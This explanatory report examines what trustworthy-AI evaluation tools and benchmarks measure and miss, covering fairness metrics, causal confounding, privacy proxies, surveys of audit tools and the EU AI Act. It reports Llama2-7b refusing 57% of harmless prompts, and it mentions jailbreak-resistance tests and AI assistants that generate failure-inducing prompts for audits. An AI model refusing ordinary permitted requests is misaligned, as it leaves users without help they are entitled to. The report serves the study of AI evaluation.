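# What trustworthy-AI evaluation tools leave unmeasured: causal reasoning, privacy and the trust of different stakeholders

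## What trustworthy-AI evaluation tools are and what they measure

Trustworthy-AI evaluation tools are software packages, test sets and checklists for judging whether people can safely rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A bank might use one to check a model that scores loan applications before deploying it, and a research group might use another to test a dozen chatbots and publish a ranking. Nearly all these tools divide trustworthiness into dimensions such as fairness, robustness and privacy. They score some dimensions numerically and assess the rest with questions that a person answers.

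The best-known tools date from 2018 to 2024. The early ones evaluated models that sort people or things into classes, such as high risk or low risk. Later ones evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools differ in which dimensions of trustworthiness they include, and even more in what counts as evidence for each.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system for a given task. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system, and of the people who run it, that would justify relying on them. Either can exist without the other. A patient may follow a symptom checker that is often wrong, and a doctor may ignore one that is nearly always right. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) makes much the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a matter of the trusted thing's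 qualities.

To measure trust, researchers must ask people whether they trust a system or watch whether they follow its advice, but measuring trustworthiness requires examining the system and its operator.

The literature often confuses trust with trustworthiness. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) define trust as the willingness of end users to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. They then describe TrustLLM, a benchmark introduced below, as measuring trust in language models across eight dimensions. TrustLLM actually scores models' answers on six dimensions and does not measure anyone's trust. A high score is evidence about the system, but it does not show whether the people who depend on that system trust it too much or too little.

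### Three families of tool

A toolkit is software that computes trust-related metrics on a model and its data. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a free Python library from IBM with more than 71 metrics for detecting bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. The user loads a table of decisions, marks the column that holds a protected attribute, such as race, gender, caste or religion, and specifies which outcome is favourable. The library then computes the metrics. IBM passed the library to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body, in July 2020, and LF AI's *AI Fairness 360* page lists ten bias-reducing algorithms and an edition in R, a language for statistics. Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that began at Microsoft, takes an ordinary performance measure, such as the error rate, and reports it separately for each group. Other toolkits focus on explanation, estimating how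 much each input, such as an applicant's income, raised or lowered a particular prediction.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) aimed to cover the field more systematically. It reviewed 600 papers, chose eight dimensions of trustworthiness, and tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets.

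| TrustLLM dimension | Definition, in short | What the benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accurate representation of information, facts and results | Misinformation, invented content, flattery of the user's views, correction of false premises |
| Safety | Keeping to safe and healthy conversation | Resistance to prompts built to defeat a model's restrictions, toxic output, help with misuse, needless refusals |
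| Fairness | Fair and impartial treatment | Stereotypes, disparagement, biased preferences |
| Robustness | Holding the level of performance under varied circumstances | Performance on noisy or unfamiliar inputs |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect autonomy, identity and dignity | Refusals to hand over personal data, agreement with human views on data use, leaked email addresses |
| Machine ethics | Moral behaviour of AI systems | Moral judgements, choices in dilemmas, several kinds of "awareness" |
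| Transparency | How much information about a system and its outputs reaches the people using it | Nothing |
| Accountability | The obligation to inform an authority of one's conduct and justify it | Nothing |

Sun and colleagues left the last two rows untested "due to the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". Their later discussion describes difficulties that a larger set of test questions would not remove. Different situations call for different amounts of transparency, and a fair evaluation would have to consider human factors such as why people seek information. Accountability is hard to assign because so many researchers, engineers and data contributors have a hand in a language model that it is unclear who is to blame for a bad answer.

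The remaining family consists of process checklists and test frameworks, which look at how an organisation builds and runs a system. Their main source in Europe is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements:

- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to make their own choices
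- safety and technical robustness
- privacy and sound management of data
- transparency
- fairness, including equal treatment and respect for diversity
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

In 2020 the same group turned these into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes ALTAI as a checklist that an organisation can use to assess its own systems. One question under privacy, for instance, is whether the organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment. Singapore's AI Verify, a government initiative launched in 2022, combines a checklist with software. It has technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For its other principles it relies on process checks, in which a company documents what it has done.

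The European list and the TrustLLM list both include fairness, robustness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. TrustLLM has no counterpart for human oversight or societal well-being, presumably because these concern how people use a model and the effects of that use, which a set of prompts does not measure. The European guidelines have no separate heading for machine ethics. Kowald and colleagues give a different list of six requirements in their survey. They observe that evaluators can use established metrics for robustness and other technical requirements, but need ethical, legal and cultural judgement for the human-centred ones.

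The suites' published findings rest on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which far stronger models have long since replaced, but researchers still use the suites' test questions and categories. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used TrustLLM as its main instrument to test whether shrinking a language model makes it less trustworthy. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) built on TrustLLM and DecodingTrust to sort all 144 papers in the proceedings of six annual workshops on trustworthy language technology. It had to add a category for explainability because neither suite benchmarks it. Privacy accounted for nine of the 144 papers and truthfulness for 38, so researchers can give very different amounts of attention to dimensions that appear on the same list.

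### One fairness metric, worked through

Suppose that a lender receives 100 applications from each of two districts, East and West, and approves 60 from East and 40 from West. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.40. Demographic parity is the requirement that such rates be equal, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between them:

0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

AI Fairness 360 calls this quantity the statistical parity difference and reports it with a sign, so it is −0.20 when East is the historically advantaged group. The library also offers the ratio of the two rates, called disparate impact, which here is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

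The metric is simple to calculate and needs only group labels and decisions, which helps to explain its popularity. But it doesn't take into account whether applicants would repay. Suppose that 60 of the East applicants and 40 of the West applicants would repay a loan, and that the lender approves exactly those people. Another metric in the library, the equal opportunity difference, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. It is zero here, because the lender has approved all of them in both districts. To close the parity gap, the lender could approve 50 applicants from each district. Even if it chose as well as possible, ten people in East who would have repaid would get no loan, ten loans in West would go to people who would not repay, and the equal opportunity difference would rise to about 17 points (50 out of 60 against 40 out of 40).

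Both metrics measure group fairness, the aim that groups receive similar treatment or outcomes. Individual fairness, the same aim for similar individuals, needs different metrics. Bellamy and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no system can satisfy all of them at once. They say the public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over software that predicts reoffending was fundamentally about which fairness metric was right. A toolkit with 71 metrics can compute them all, but the user still has to choose which one to apply.

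### From a concept to a score

Operationalising a requirement means turning it into something people can measure. This takes three steps: defining the concept (such as what "privacy" means in this context), choosing an observable indicator to stand in for it, and writing a rule that converts observations into a score. A tool can go wrong at each step, and there are published examples of all three failures.

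The most common problem is with the concept of trustworthiness itself. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) collects definitions from the literature that describe quite different things. One is based on a model's readiness for direct use in the real world and its resilience under attack. Another concerns perceived trustworthiness, which depends on how realistic a piece of content is, where it appears and how much people already trust its source. Two tools built on these definitions could both work as intended and still rate the same model differently.

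An indicator fails when its value changes for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is meant to measure. In one of TrustLLM's privacy tasks, the model plays a database manager who holds personal details on several people. An outsider makes 280 variations of a request for someone's details, such as a bank account number or home address. The score is the share of requests the model refuses. Llama2-7b refused them all, but in the same study it also refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts, so its perfect score may reflect general caution as much as any understanding of privacy.

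Another of the privacy tasks supports this reading. The models rated how far people would accept various uses of personal data, and Sun and colleagues compared the ratings with those of human annotators. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, Llama2-7b reached 0.10, the second-lowest figure of the 16 models. Google's PaLM 2 reached 0.57, the third-highest, yet it refused only 9% of the requests for personal data, which was nearly the worst score. The two indicators have the same name but rank these two models in opposite order. When the prompt included a reminder of the privacy policy, PaLM 2 refused all the requests.

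Even when an indicator is sound, a faulty scoring rule can distort the result. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, measured how often small models comply with harmful requests, using 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A script counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry, but". The apostrophes in these phrases were straight, so the script missed refusals with curly apostrophes and counted them as compliance. This made the apparent attack success rate of one model, Llama 3.2 1B, several times too high, which looked like a collapse in safety, until Paramkusham found and corrected the error.

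Averaging is a less obvious hazard of the same kind. Lin and colleagues use the mean of a model's scores on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness as their indicator of its trustworthiness. After one severe form of pruning (the removal of a large share of a model's internal weights), Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 points on ethics, 24 on robustness and 7 on privacy. But its fairness score doubled from 36 to 72, so the average fell by only about four points. Anyone who saw only the average would think a badly damaged model was slightly weaker, and wouldn't know to ask why pruning raised the fairness score.

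### Observation, intervention and cause

The parity gap is an observational metric, meaning that it is computed from data as they occur, without deliberately changing anything. An everyday example shows what such metrics can and cannot reveal. At a beach, daily ice cream sales and the number of swimmers lifeguards rescue each day tend to rise and fall together. This association is real, and anyone who records both will find it.

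An intervention is a deliberate change to one variable, made or imagined, to see what follows. For example, closing a beach's ice-cream kiosk for a week in July will not keep lifeguards any less busy, even though ice-cream sales and rescues rise together, because hot weather increases both. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which directly affect which. In this example, one arrow runs from hot weather to ice-cream sales and another from hot weather to rescues, but none connects sales and rescues. The association between sales and rescues is due to confounding, which occurs when a third variable affects two others and creates a misleading association between them.

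The same thing can happen at the lender. Suppose it looks only at income, and approves every applicant with a high income and one in five of the rest. If 50 of the East applicants have high incomes, the lender approves those 50 and 10 of the others, for a total of 60. If 25 of the West applicants have high incomes, it approves those 25 and 15 of the others, for a total of 40. Income affects both where people can afford to live and whether they get a loan, and it accounts for the entire gap.

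A rival lender might mark applications down simply because they come from West and still end up with the same 60 and 40 approvals, so its parity gap would also be 20 points. An intervention can distinguish the two lenders. It involves changing the district on an application, keeping the income the same, and resubmitting the application. The first lender's decision never changes, but some of the rival's decisions do.

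The first lender may still be unfair. If incomes in West are low because of past discrimination, many people would say it is. But a causal graph at least shows which arrow the disagreement is about, which the parity gap alone cannot show.

### Three senses of "missing"

Sun and colleagues compared 25 benchmarks, including their own, and marked which of six dimensions each one covers. Only eight cover privacy, while 16 cover safety. However, most of the 25 are specialised and test for one or two things, such as invented facts or resistance to attack. All five benchmarks that cover four or more dimensions include privacy, and the European guidelines also name it. Critics can still be right that evaluation tools neglect privacy, because a dimension can be missing from a tool in three different ways.

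A dimension may be *absent*, meaning that the tool contains nothing about it. For example, privacy is not among the seven metrics that the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a large benchmark project, applied to 30 models. *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) lists the metrics as accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

An aspect of trustworthiness may be covered only by a checklist. ALTAI has questions on privacy, but the organisation being assessed answers them itself, and a "yes" shows only that a procedure exists, not that it works. Human oversight and accountability are usually covered only by checklists too.

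Or a tool may *measure a dimension by a narrow proxy*, so that the score bears the dimension's name but reflects only a small part of it. TrustLLM defines privacy as norms and practices that protect autonomy, identity and dignity, but scores refusals, agreement with human raters and leaked email addresses. DecodingTrust looks mainly for personal information that leaks from the training data or from earlier in a conversation. These are reasonable tests, and others exist, such as membership inference, which tests whether a given record can be recognised as part of a model's training data. But a company could keep every conversation indefinitely and sell the contents without changing its model's score in either suite.

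The three senses call for different remedies. An absent dimension needs a test, and a checklist item needs evidence that the procedure works. A narrow proxy is the hardest to notice because the dimension already has a score. Only a comparison with the wider concept, which the two privacy tasks in TrustLLM allow, can show how much of the dimension that score covers.

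## Surveys of the tools and interviews with their users

TrustLLM and the European assessment list are two of many hundreds of tools. To find out how typical their gaps are, some researchers have counted tools and sorted them by purpose, while others have asked the people who build and audit AI systems what they use and what they still lack. Neither method can show whether a tool does any good, and few researchers have studied that.

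### The OECD catalogue

The largest count draws on an online catalogue run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with its own AI principles. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 are trust marks, which are certificates or labels that an organisation can earn by meeting set criteria. The OECD tags each tool with the aims it supports and sorts the tools into three types.

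Transparency is the most common aim of the tools in the catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness. Relatively few tools address explainability or digital security, and very few address environmental sustainability. This pattern varies by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Examples | Most frequent aims | Neglected aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Software libraries, algorithms, platforms | Transparency, robustness and fairness, which together account for most technical tools | Explainability, security |
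| Procedural | Checklists, policy templates, documentation standards | Transparency, fairness, privacy | Explainability, data governance, digital security, sustainability |
| Educational (the smallest group) | Courses, training programmes, best-practice guides | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human agency and control | Explainability, data governance, digital security, sustainability |

Privacy is prominent among the procedural and educational tools but not among the technical ones. Papademas and colleagues mention consent checklists and data management policies as typical procedural tools for it. An organisation can therefore easily find a privacy form or course, but it has less choice of software that tests what its system does with personal data, so privacy is often covered only by a checklist.

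Transparency ranks high in the OECD's count even though TrustLLM does not score it, because the OECD includes tools that support an aim, whether or not they measure it. For example, a template for recording where training data came from supports transparency, but a company can complete every field without anyone learning how transparent its system is to its users. A long list of tools for an aim is therefore weak evidence that anyone can measure it.

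The catalogue also records which stage of a system's life each of the 24 trust marks covers and who it is meant for. The marks mostly cover checking a finished model and monitoring it in operation, and much less often planning, design and data collection. The intended users are mainly data scientists, developers and business leaders, and often all of an organisation's employees. Far fewer marks are meant for policymakers, regulators and the wider public sector. The skills the marks require include programming and data management.

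Papademas and colleagues conclude that the certification marks are largely a form of industry self-governance. That is plausible, but 24 certification schemes are poor evidence about the other 914 tools. The marks may concentrate on finished systems because certifiers need something to inspect.

### The 390 audit tools

An AI audit is an independent evaluation of a deployed system's performance, fairness or safety. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools that people use or could use for audits. They began in August 2022 with academic papers, news articles, government reports and legal documents, then searched Google and GitHub, and kept adding tools until September 2023. Because they covered every stage of an audit, their collection includes tools that a list of metrics would leave out, such as databases of past AI failures and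 forums for campaigners.

The paper sorts the tools into seven stages. The counts below come from its text. Its summary table gives slightly higher figures for most stages, including 194 for standards and 126 for performance. Both sets of counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage.

| Stage of the audit | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
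| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Decide which principles and norms to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine a company's model or data with its cooperation | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Compute metrics and explain a model's behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
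| Advocacy | Organise a response to the harms found | 13 |

The standards and performance stages have 300 entries combined, while harms discovery, communication and advocacy have 58. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents and 41 are checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% include any code or data. Six of the standards tools, including Microsoft's Community Jury, are methods for participatory standard-setting, in which the people a system affects help choose the criteria for judging it.

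Within performance analysis, 63 tools deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explanation and 27 with fairness. Only two are specifically for qualitative analysis. Privacy has no heading in this category. It appears under transparency infrastructure, where some tools let a company share data with auditors without exposing the individuals in it. Those tools protect privacy during an audit but don't test whether the audited system protects it.

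Causal analysis has no heading either, though some auditors do something close to it when they collect data. They use Selenium, a free program that automates a web browser, to visit a platform under invented user profiles, known as sock puppets. An auditor could create many pairs of profiles that differ only in gender and record which job advertisements each one sees. This is an intervention, and a fairness toolkit cannot intervene if it only receives a table of past decisions.

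Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of tools has a strong Western slant. They searched in English and drew on their own work as auditors. They also tried translated queries on search engines such as Baidu, found nothing new, and concluded that their method had probably missed tools from outside the West.

### Why the counts disagree

Explainability is a useful test of how far these surveys can be trusted, because their findings on it differ. Few tools in the OECD catalogue address it, yet the audit tools include more for explanation than for fairness. A third survey, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), from the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed more than 30 governance tools and related guidance documents from 13 national jurisdictions. It found that the overwhelming majority of the tools emphasised fairness and explainability.

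Much of the disagreement probably comes from labels. One collection might label an explanation method "transparency" and another "explainability", and Papademas and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two is unclear. They class defence against adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to mislead a model, as digital security. Ojewale and colleagues put adversarial testing under accuracy, while DecodingTrust puts it under robustness. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding any entries, so the apparent shortage of security tools may partly reflect how the OECD labels tools.

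Reviews of the research literature have a similar problem with search terms. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) searched 63 publications for metrics for each of the seven European requirements. Fairness was the most developed, with established metrics for groups and individuals and newer ones for people who belong to several protected groups at once. The fairness metrics include counterfactual ones, which address how a decision would have turned out for the same person in a different group, so at least part of fairness research already involves causal reasoning.

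For transparency, they found few metrics and little standardisation. One proposal measures the diversity of a system's data by comparing the number and size of the available sources with the dataset used. For stakeholder participation, they found questions instead of metrics. The European assessment list has one general question on whether stakeholders took part in the design, and other questionnaires have questions on whether experts or the community did.

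However, the review's main search required each paper to contain one of seven terms: bias, fairness, trust, explainability, ethics, governance or transparency. Two of these concern fairness and none concerns privacy, robustness or accountability, so the search was more likely to find fairness metrics than privacy metrics. The finding that there are plenty of fairness metrics agrees with the counts of tools, but the review is weak evidence that privacy research is less mature.

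In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) also examined how evaluators apply such criteria. They sorted the methods in 34 papers into automated, semi-automated, manual and conceptual, where "conceptual" means lacking practical detail or untested. Conceptual methods were the most common. The automated and semi-automated ones mostly dealt with fairness, and manual questionnaires covered a broader range of requirements. One semi-automated tool, FairHIL, shows people who are not AI experts a causal graph alongside other charts so that they can look for unfairness in a model, adjust the weight of its inputs and retrain it. It is one of the few tools that show causal information to the person judging the system.

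### What practitioners ask for

Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. They held 27 interviews, 22 in North America and five in Europe, starting with their own professional contacts. The interviewees came from technology companies, universities, newsrooms, non-profits, consultancies and government agencies.

Several interviewees wanted help with parts of an audit unrelated to fairness. One auditor from a civil-society group asked for "tools that describe the non-fairness components of an audit". A government interviewee wanted a single resource covering explainability, privacy and transparency. That team had to find and combine open-source tools itself, and needed expertise just to know what to look for. Some of what these auditors need may therefore already exist but be hard to find. Others thought the available frameworks were too vague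 to apply, or couldn't tell which metrics would satisfy a legal requirement.

An auditor at a start-up was not convinced that some of the methods were valid. Another interviewee pointed out that a tester who changes a model's inputs freely can end up with combinations that no real user would have. For example, if a test changes a job applicant's age from 25 to 55 but leaves their work experience at three years, the result describes a very unusual applicant. To change the right inputs together, the tester has to know which inputs depend on which others. A causal graph records these dependencies.

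Difficulty getting data was among the most frequent complaints. Platforms had withdrawn access or raised its price, and some auditors believed that companies gave access only to people likely to praise them. One journalist wanted the law to require an interface that let researchers test a platform with different user profiles and locations. Without such access, auditors collect data from outside the platform and run legal risks. They particularly worried about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which has no clear exemption for research in the public interest.

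Companies can also invoke privacy to block tests of how their platforms treat people, because such tests need data about people. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool through which volunteers donated data. The company initially suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed away from that claim when the commission called it inaccurate.

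*Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 23 people who build AI systems and interviewed 11 more, using the same questions. It asked which of four principles they had encountered in their projects. Of the 34, 20 had encountered privacy, 18 transparency, 17 security and 13 fairness. This order is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the available technical tools, which mostly address three aims, including fairness.

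The most likely reason is the law. Baldassarre and colleagues note that European companies must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, whereas fairness had no equally clear rules. They add that practitioners may not always recognise a fairness problem. The figures do not show that these companies measured privacy well, or at all, because someone who once completed a data protection assessment could truthfully report having encountered the privacy principle.

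The practitioners also rated tools that their teams might find useful. Among tools for preventing problems, they gave the highest rating to one that would explain a model after it is built. Such tools exist, so Baldassarre and colleagues suspect that practitioners either don't know about them or find them unsuitable. Among tools for dealing with problems, they rated one for monitoring a model after release highest, followed by practical guidance for the whole development process. Tools for auditing after the fact were among the lowest rated.

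These answers are hard to generalise from because the respondents were recruited through personal networks and had worked in AI for only two years on average. When two researchers independently assigned themes to 23 interview quotations, their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their differences by discussion, but the interview themes are less reliable than the counts of survey answers.

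### Popular measures in the wrong place

A catalogue gives sound and misleading tools the same weight. Kaye and Dixon are unusual in examining what the tools recommend. More than 38% of the governance tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers have found problematic, as did at least 12 items in the OECD catalogue. These figures include bare mentions, so they overstate how many tools use a faulty measure. But the tools came mostly from governments and international organisations, whose advice others are likely to follow.

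One of their case studies concerns the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under guidelines from 1978, if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, US agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The lender in the previous section, whose ratio was about 67%, would fail this test. If the lender approved eight more applicants from West, its ratio would be exactly 80% and it would pass.

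US regulators never meant the threshold to decide by itself whether a gap is unlawful. The guidelines allow for smaller gaps that are unlawful and larger ones that are not, and in 2023 the head of the agency that enforces them described the rule as a check used at the start of an investigation. Programmers have nevertheless written the 80% figure into fairness software, which people now use outside employment and outside the United States. Like the parity gap, the figure doesn't show what causes a disparity.

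The other case study concerns SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining individual predictions. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, showing, for example, how many points of a credit score are attributed to income and how many to age. Researchers have questioned whether such figures suit the ways people use them. Ojewale and colleagues cite an argument that they may be unsuitable for recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change to get a different decision. Yet SHAP was the most popular performance analysis tool they found on GitHub, and official guidance often suggests it.

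Kaye and Dixon also describe "fairness gerrymandering", where a system looks fair when each group is checked separately but is unfair to people in certain combinations of groups. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply for loans, and a lender approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else. The approval rate is 50% for each race and 50% for each gender. A tool that checks race and gender separately would show no gap, even though the lender turned down every Black woman.

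As a remedy, they recommend checking whether each metric measures what the policy is meant to achieve. Researchers who audited two commercial systems for predicting job applicants' personalities did this and found the results too unstable for the systems to count as valid tests. Chile's guidance on buying AI for the public sector takes a step in the same direction by making the purchasing body, not the vendor, responsible for determining which fairness metrics are appropriate.

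### Whether the tools change practice

A tool can be valid and popular and still make no difference to the systems people build. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined how developers and researchers had evaluated such tools in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*. They distinguish usability, which is how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, which is how far its use in a particular setting causes the outcome it was designed for. For example, a form for documenting datasets is usable if engineers can complete it easily, but effective only if it leads to an improvement such as less misuse of data.

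Whether a tool is effective is thus a causal question, open to the same confounding as the link between ice-cream sales and rescues. Teams that already take fairness seriously are probably more likely to adopt a fairness toolkit. If their products turn out fairer than other teams', the toolkit may not be the cause.

Berman and colleagues identified 243 tools, excluded those that did not fit their definition, and chose 27 of the remaining 145 to represent a wide range of types and makers. They then analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of those 27 tools. Most of the evaluations dealt with usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two of these reported "initial effectiveness", one based on trying out a workshop guide in a classroom and the other on a series of pilot workshops. The list of evaluation methods in the 37 publications includes workshops, worked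 examples, interviews and surveys, but not controlled trials.

Many evaluations also took place in conditions unlike those of a working team. Typically, one person worked alone with a tool and a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. Real development involves colleagues, managers and deadlines, and an engineer who finds a fairness problem may lack the authority to act on it. Even under test conditions, almost half of the participants in one study could not correctly interpret what a model had done when they relied on the tool alone.

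The sample is not exhaustive, and the search ended in December 2022. It also covers only public documents, so companies may have better unpublished evidence, though buyers and regulators cannot see that either. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education research, where the US Department of Education set up a clearinghouse to judge the quality of studies on teaching methods. They acknowledge that trials would be difficult, partly because software often changes during a trial.

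McCormack and Bendechache cite some direct evidence about individual toolkits. Researchers who used AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn to reduce age bias in job selection found that the toolkits needed too much human effort to be practical in real applications. McCormack and Bendechache also describe a rival toolkit, fairkit-learn, which achieved a better balance between fairness and accuracy than students did using AI Fairness 360. Neither result shows what happens when a company adopts one of these tools for its own products.

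What happens after a team finds a problem may matter more. Baldassarre and colleagues asked their 34 practitioners about this. Twelve said their team had dealt with the problem, five said a third party had, and 17 said nobody had fixed it. The paper gives reasons from 12 people. Seven said a solution would take too long to implement, six said it would probably make the system perform worse, and five had no tool to automate the repair. None said their team had been unable to think of a solution.

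The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that better metrics would not have helped many of these teams, which already knew about the problem. Auditors face similar obstacles later. Some told Ojewale and colleagues that the organisations they audited had blocked publication of the results or restricted the scope of the audit.

### Whose needs the studies record

Nearly everyone interviewed builds, audits or governs AI systems for a living. Auditors recognised that people affected by these systems could identify harms that auditors would miss. They also worried about consulting such people for show or without paying them, which Ojewale and colleagues call "participation washing". But this is the auditors' account of what affected people can offer. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might care more about how to appeal than about any metric in a toolkit, and these interviews could not reveal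 that.

Needs differ even within organisations. McCormack and Bendechache cite research in which engineers and legal experts required different kinds of transparency from the same technology. A single transparency score would hide that difference. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, argues that trustworthiness has several dimensions that need to fit the context of use, so there is no single scale on which every system should aim for a higher score.

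Other interview studies from 2026 cover newer systems and add a little to the earlier findings. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about leaderboards, the public rankings of language models. Participants from all four research areas represented worried about manipulated benchmarks and unclear costs. The two from systems and privacy research, who use language models but do not produce benchmarks, talked mainly about choosing a model and about metrics that the leaderboards lack.

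Tools are also beginning to appear for the audit stages that had few in 2023. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a set of AI assistants for auditing a shopping agent. One generates prompts designed to make the agent fail, another flags possible failures in its answers, and a third drafts the audit report. The study included four industry practitioners, all working at or with the same e-commerce platform. If auditors adopt such assistants, they will have to check whether the assistants miss the same kinds of failure as the system under audit.

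This newer work still includes few affected people. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) draws on interviews with professionals in a small, specialised field whose work concerns exploitation, but none with survivors or other affected people. There can be good ethical reasons for not asking survivors to take part in a study, but without them the paper records only the professionals' view of what responsible AI requires.

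## Checking benchmarks against legal and ethical requirements

Some auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they could not tell which metrics would satisfy a legal requirement. Other researchers have approached this problem by taking a list of legal requirements, breaking each one into measurable parts, and looking for a test of each part. This method can show where no test exists, whereas a catalogue of tools can show only which categories have few entries.

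Suppose an AI system is required to protect personal data. For a language model, one measurable part of this requirement is that it should not repeat personal details from its training data, which a tester can check by giving the model someone's name and asking for that person's email address. The method can fail if no part of a requirement applies to a model, if a part has no test, or if the test is so weak that every model passes. It also cannot find gaps in the testing of requirements that the original list omits.

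### The EU AI Act and its dates

Most of this research starts from the EU AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. The Act bans some practices, including most emotion recognition at work, and imposes strict conditions on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. It treats the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk" and gives their makers extra duties.

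The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first provisions, including the bans, have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most other duties since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due then, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Companies that make general-purpose models therefore have legal duties now, while those that sell or use high-risk systems have about another year, or longer, to work out how to demonstrate things like human oversight.

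### COMPL-AI, principle by principle

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive attempt to translate the Act into tests for language models. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, began with six ethical principles from the Act's preamble. COMPL-AI has no category for accountability because the preamble mentions it without defining it. For each principle, the researchers collected the Act's requirements, restated them in technical terms and chose existing benchmarks to match. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and the overall result is a simple average.

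| Principle | What COMPL-AI tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing | The whole principle |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy when the wording of a question changes, consistency, resistance to hostile instructions | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Toxicity and bias in training data, recall of copyrighted books, recall of personal data | What happens to users' data |
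| Transparency | General ability, calibration, whether the model denies being human, watermarks | Explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Stereotypes, the effect of a person's sex on judgements about income, recommendations to different groups | Equal access and the involvement of diverse people |
| Social and environmental well-being | Toxic output, plus a form for estimating energy use and emissions | Long-term effects on society and democracy |

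The principle of human agency requires that people can control and oversee an AI system. Guldimann and colleagues decided that this concerns society and the system as a whole, and places no technical requirement on the model itself. That is a reasonable reading, but it means oversight does not affect the overall score. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.84, the highest of the 12 models, is an average over the other five principles.

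Corrigibility comes from an article of the Act on which uses of AI should count as high-risk. One factor is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Guldimann and colleagues found no clear technical definition of this and no benchmark for it, and they noted that it depends heavily on parts of the system other than the model. For example, when a model wrongly flags a benefit claim as fraudulent, the mistake is easy to correct if a caseworker checks the claim before payments stop, and much harder if payments stop automatically and an appeal takes a year. AI safety researchers usually use "corrigibility" to mean whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, and a test of that would not show whether anyone can reverse a benefits decision.

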